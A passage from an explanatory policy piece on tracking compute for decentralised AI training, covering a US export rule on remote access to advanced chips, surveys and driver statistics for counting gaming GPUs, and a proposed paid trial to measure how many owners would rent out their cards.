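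The new US rule goes some way towards this. It requires a licence when a supplier knows that a data centre will provide more than 12 million in Total Processing Performance, or about 750 H100s, to a company based in China or certain other countries. Suppliers are expected to keep records of the data centre's customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Katten notes that digitally linked sites count as one data centre if they share resources or balance workloads. Regulators could copy that definition for decentralised runs, though the rule covers only data centres and so doesn't apply to most members of these networks.

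The rule took effect on 19 November 2026, but its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department had previously said export rules did not cover providing computing power as a service. The department had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority from Congress.

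**Hardware surveys** could cover the gaming cards that the other official methods miss. Unlike Valve, a statistics office could survey a random sample of the population. It could ask how many cards people own, how many still work, how often they are used and whether their owners would rent them out. If 1% of 10,000 owners said yes, the true share would probably be between about 0.8% and 1.2%, allowing only for random sampling error. The same survey would be too small to estimate the share of owners who volunteer their cards, because a participation rate of 0.01% would mean only about one volunteer in the sample.

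**Driver statistics** could provide the most detail. The driver, the software that lets a computer use its graphics card, can identify the card's model and memory and could record how many hours it is idle. That record could show when someone is at home, so the manufacturer should add up the results on the user's machine or remove anything that identifies the user before storing them. Published national totals for each model would be enough for an estimate. Privacy laws, which differ between countries, would affect what companies could collect.

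### Which improvement would help most?

Most official methods count the installed stock, which is the wrong priority for gaming cards. The 90% range for the effective compute of paid gaming cards currently extends a factor of 17 above and below the central estimate. The effect of each improvement follows from the formula used to calculate that range:

| Improvement | Factor above and below the central estimate |
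|---|---|
| None | 17 |
| Exact count of working cards | 16 |
| Exact figures for stock, memory and availability, from driver statistics | 11 |
| Participation known to within a fivefold range | 9 |
| Both driver statistics and better participation data | 5 |

A trial would measure participation better than a survey, because people may say they would join and then not bother. Researchers could offer to pay a random sample of 20,000 owners to run training software for several months. About 20 would accept if the low participation rate is right, 200 if the central rate is, and 1,000 if the high rate is, so even a rough result would rule out much of the current range. The trial would also show how long people stay and how many hours they contribute.

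Owners of small clusters should get a similar offer, because they are easier to find than gamers and would supply most of the computing power in the central case.
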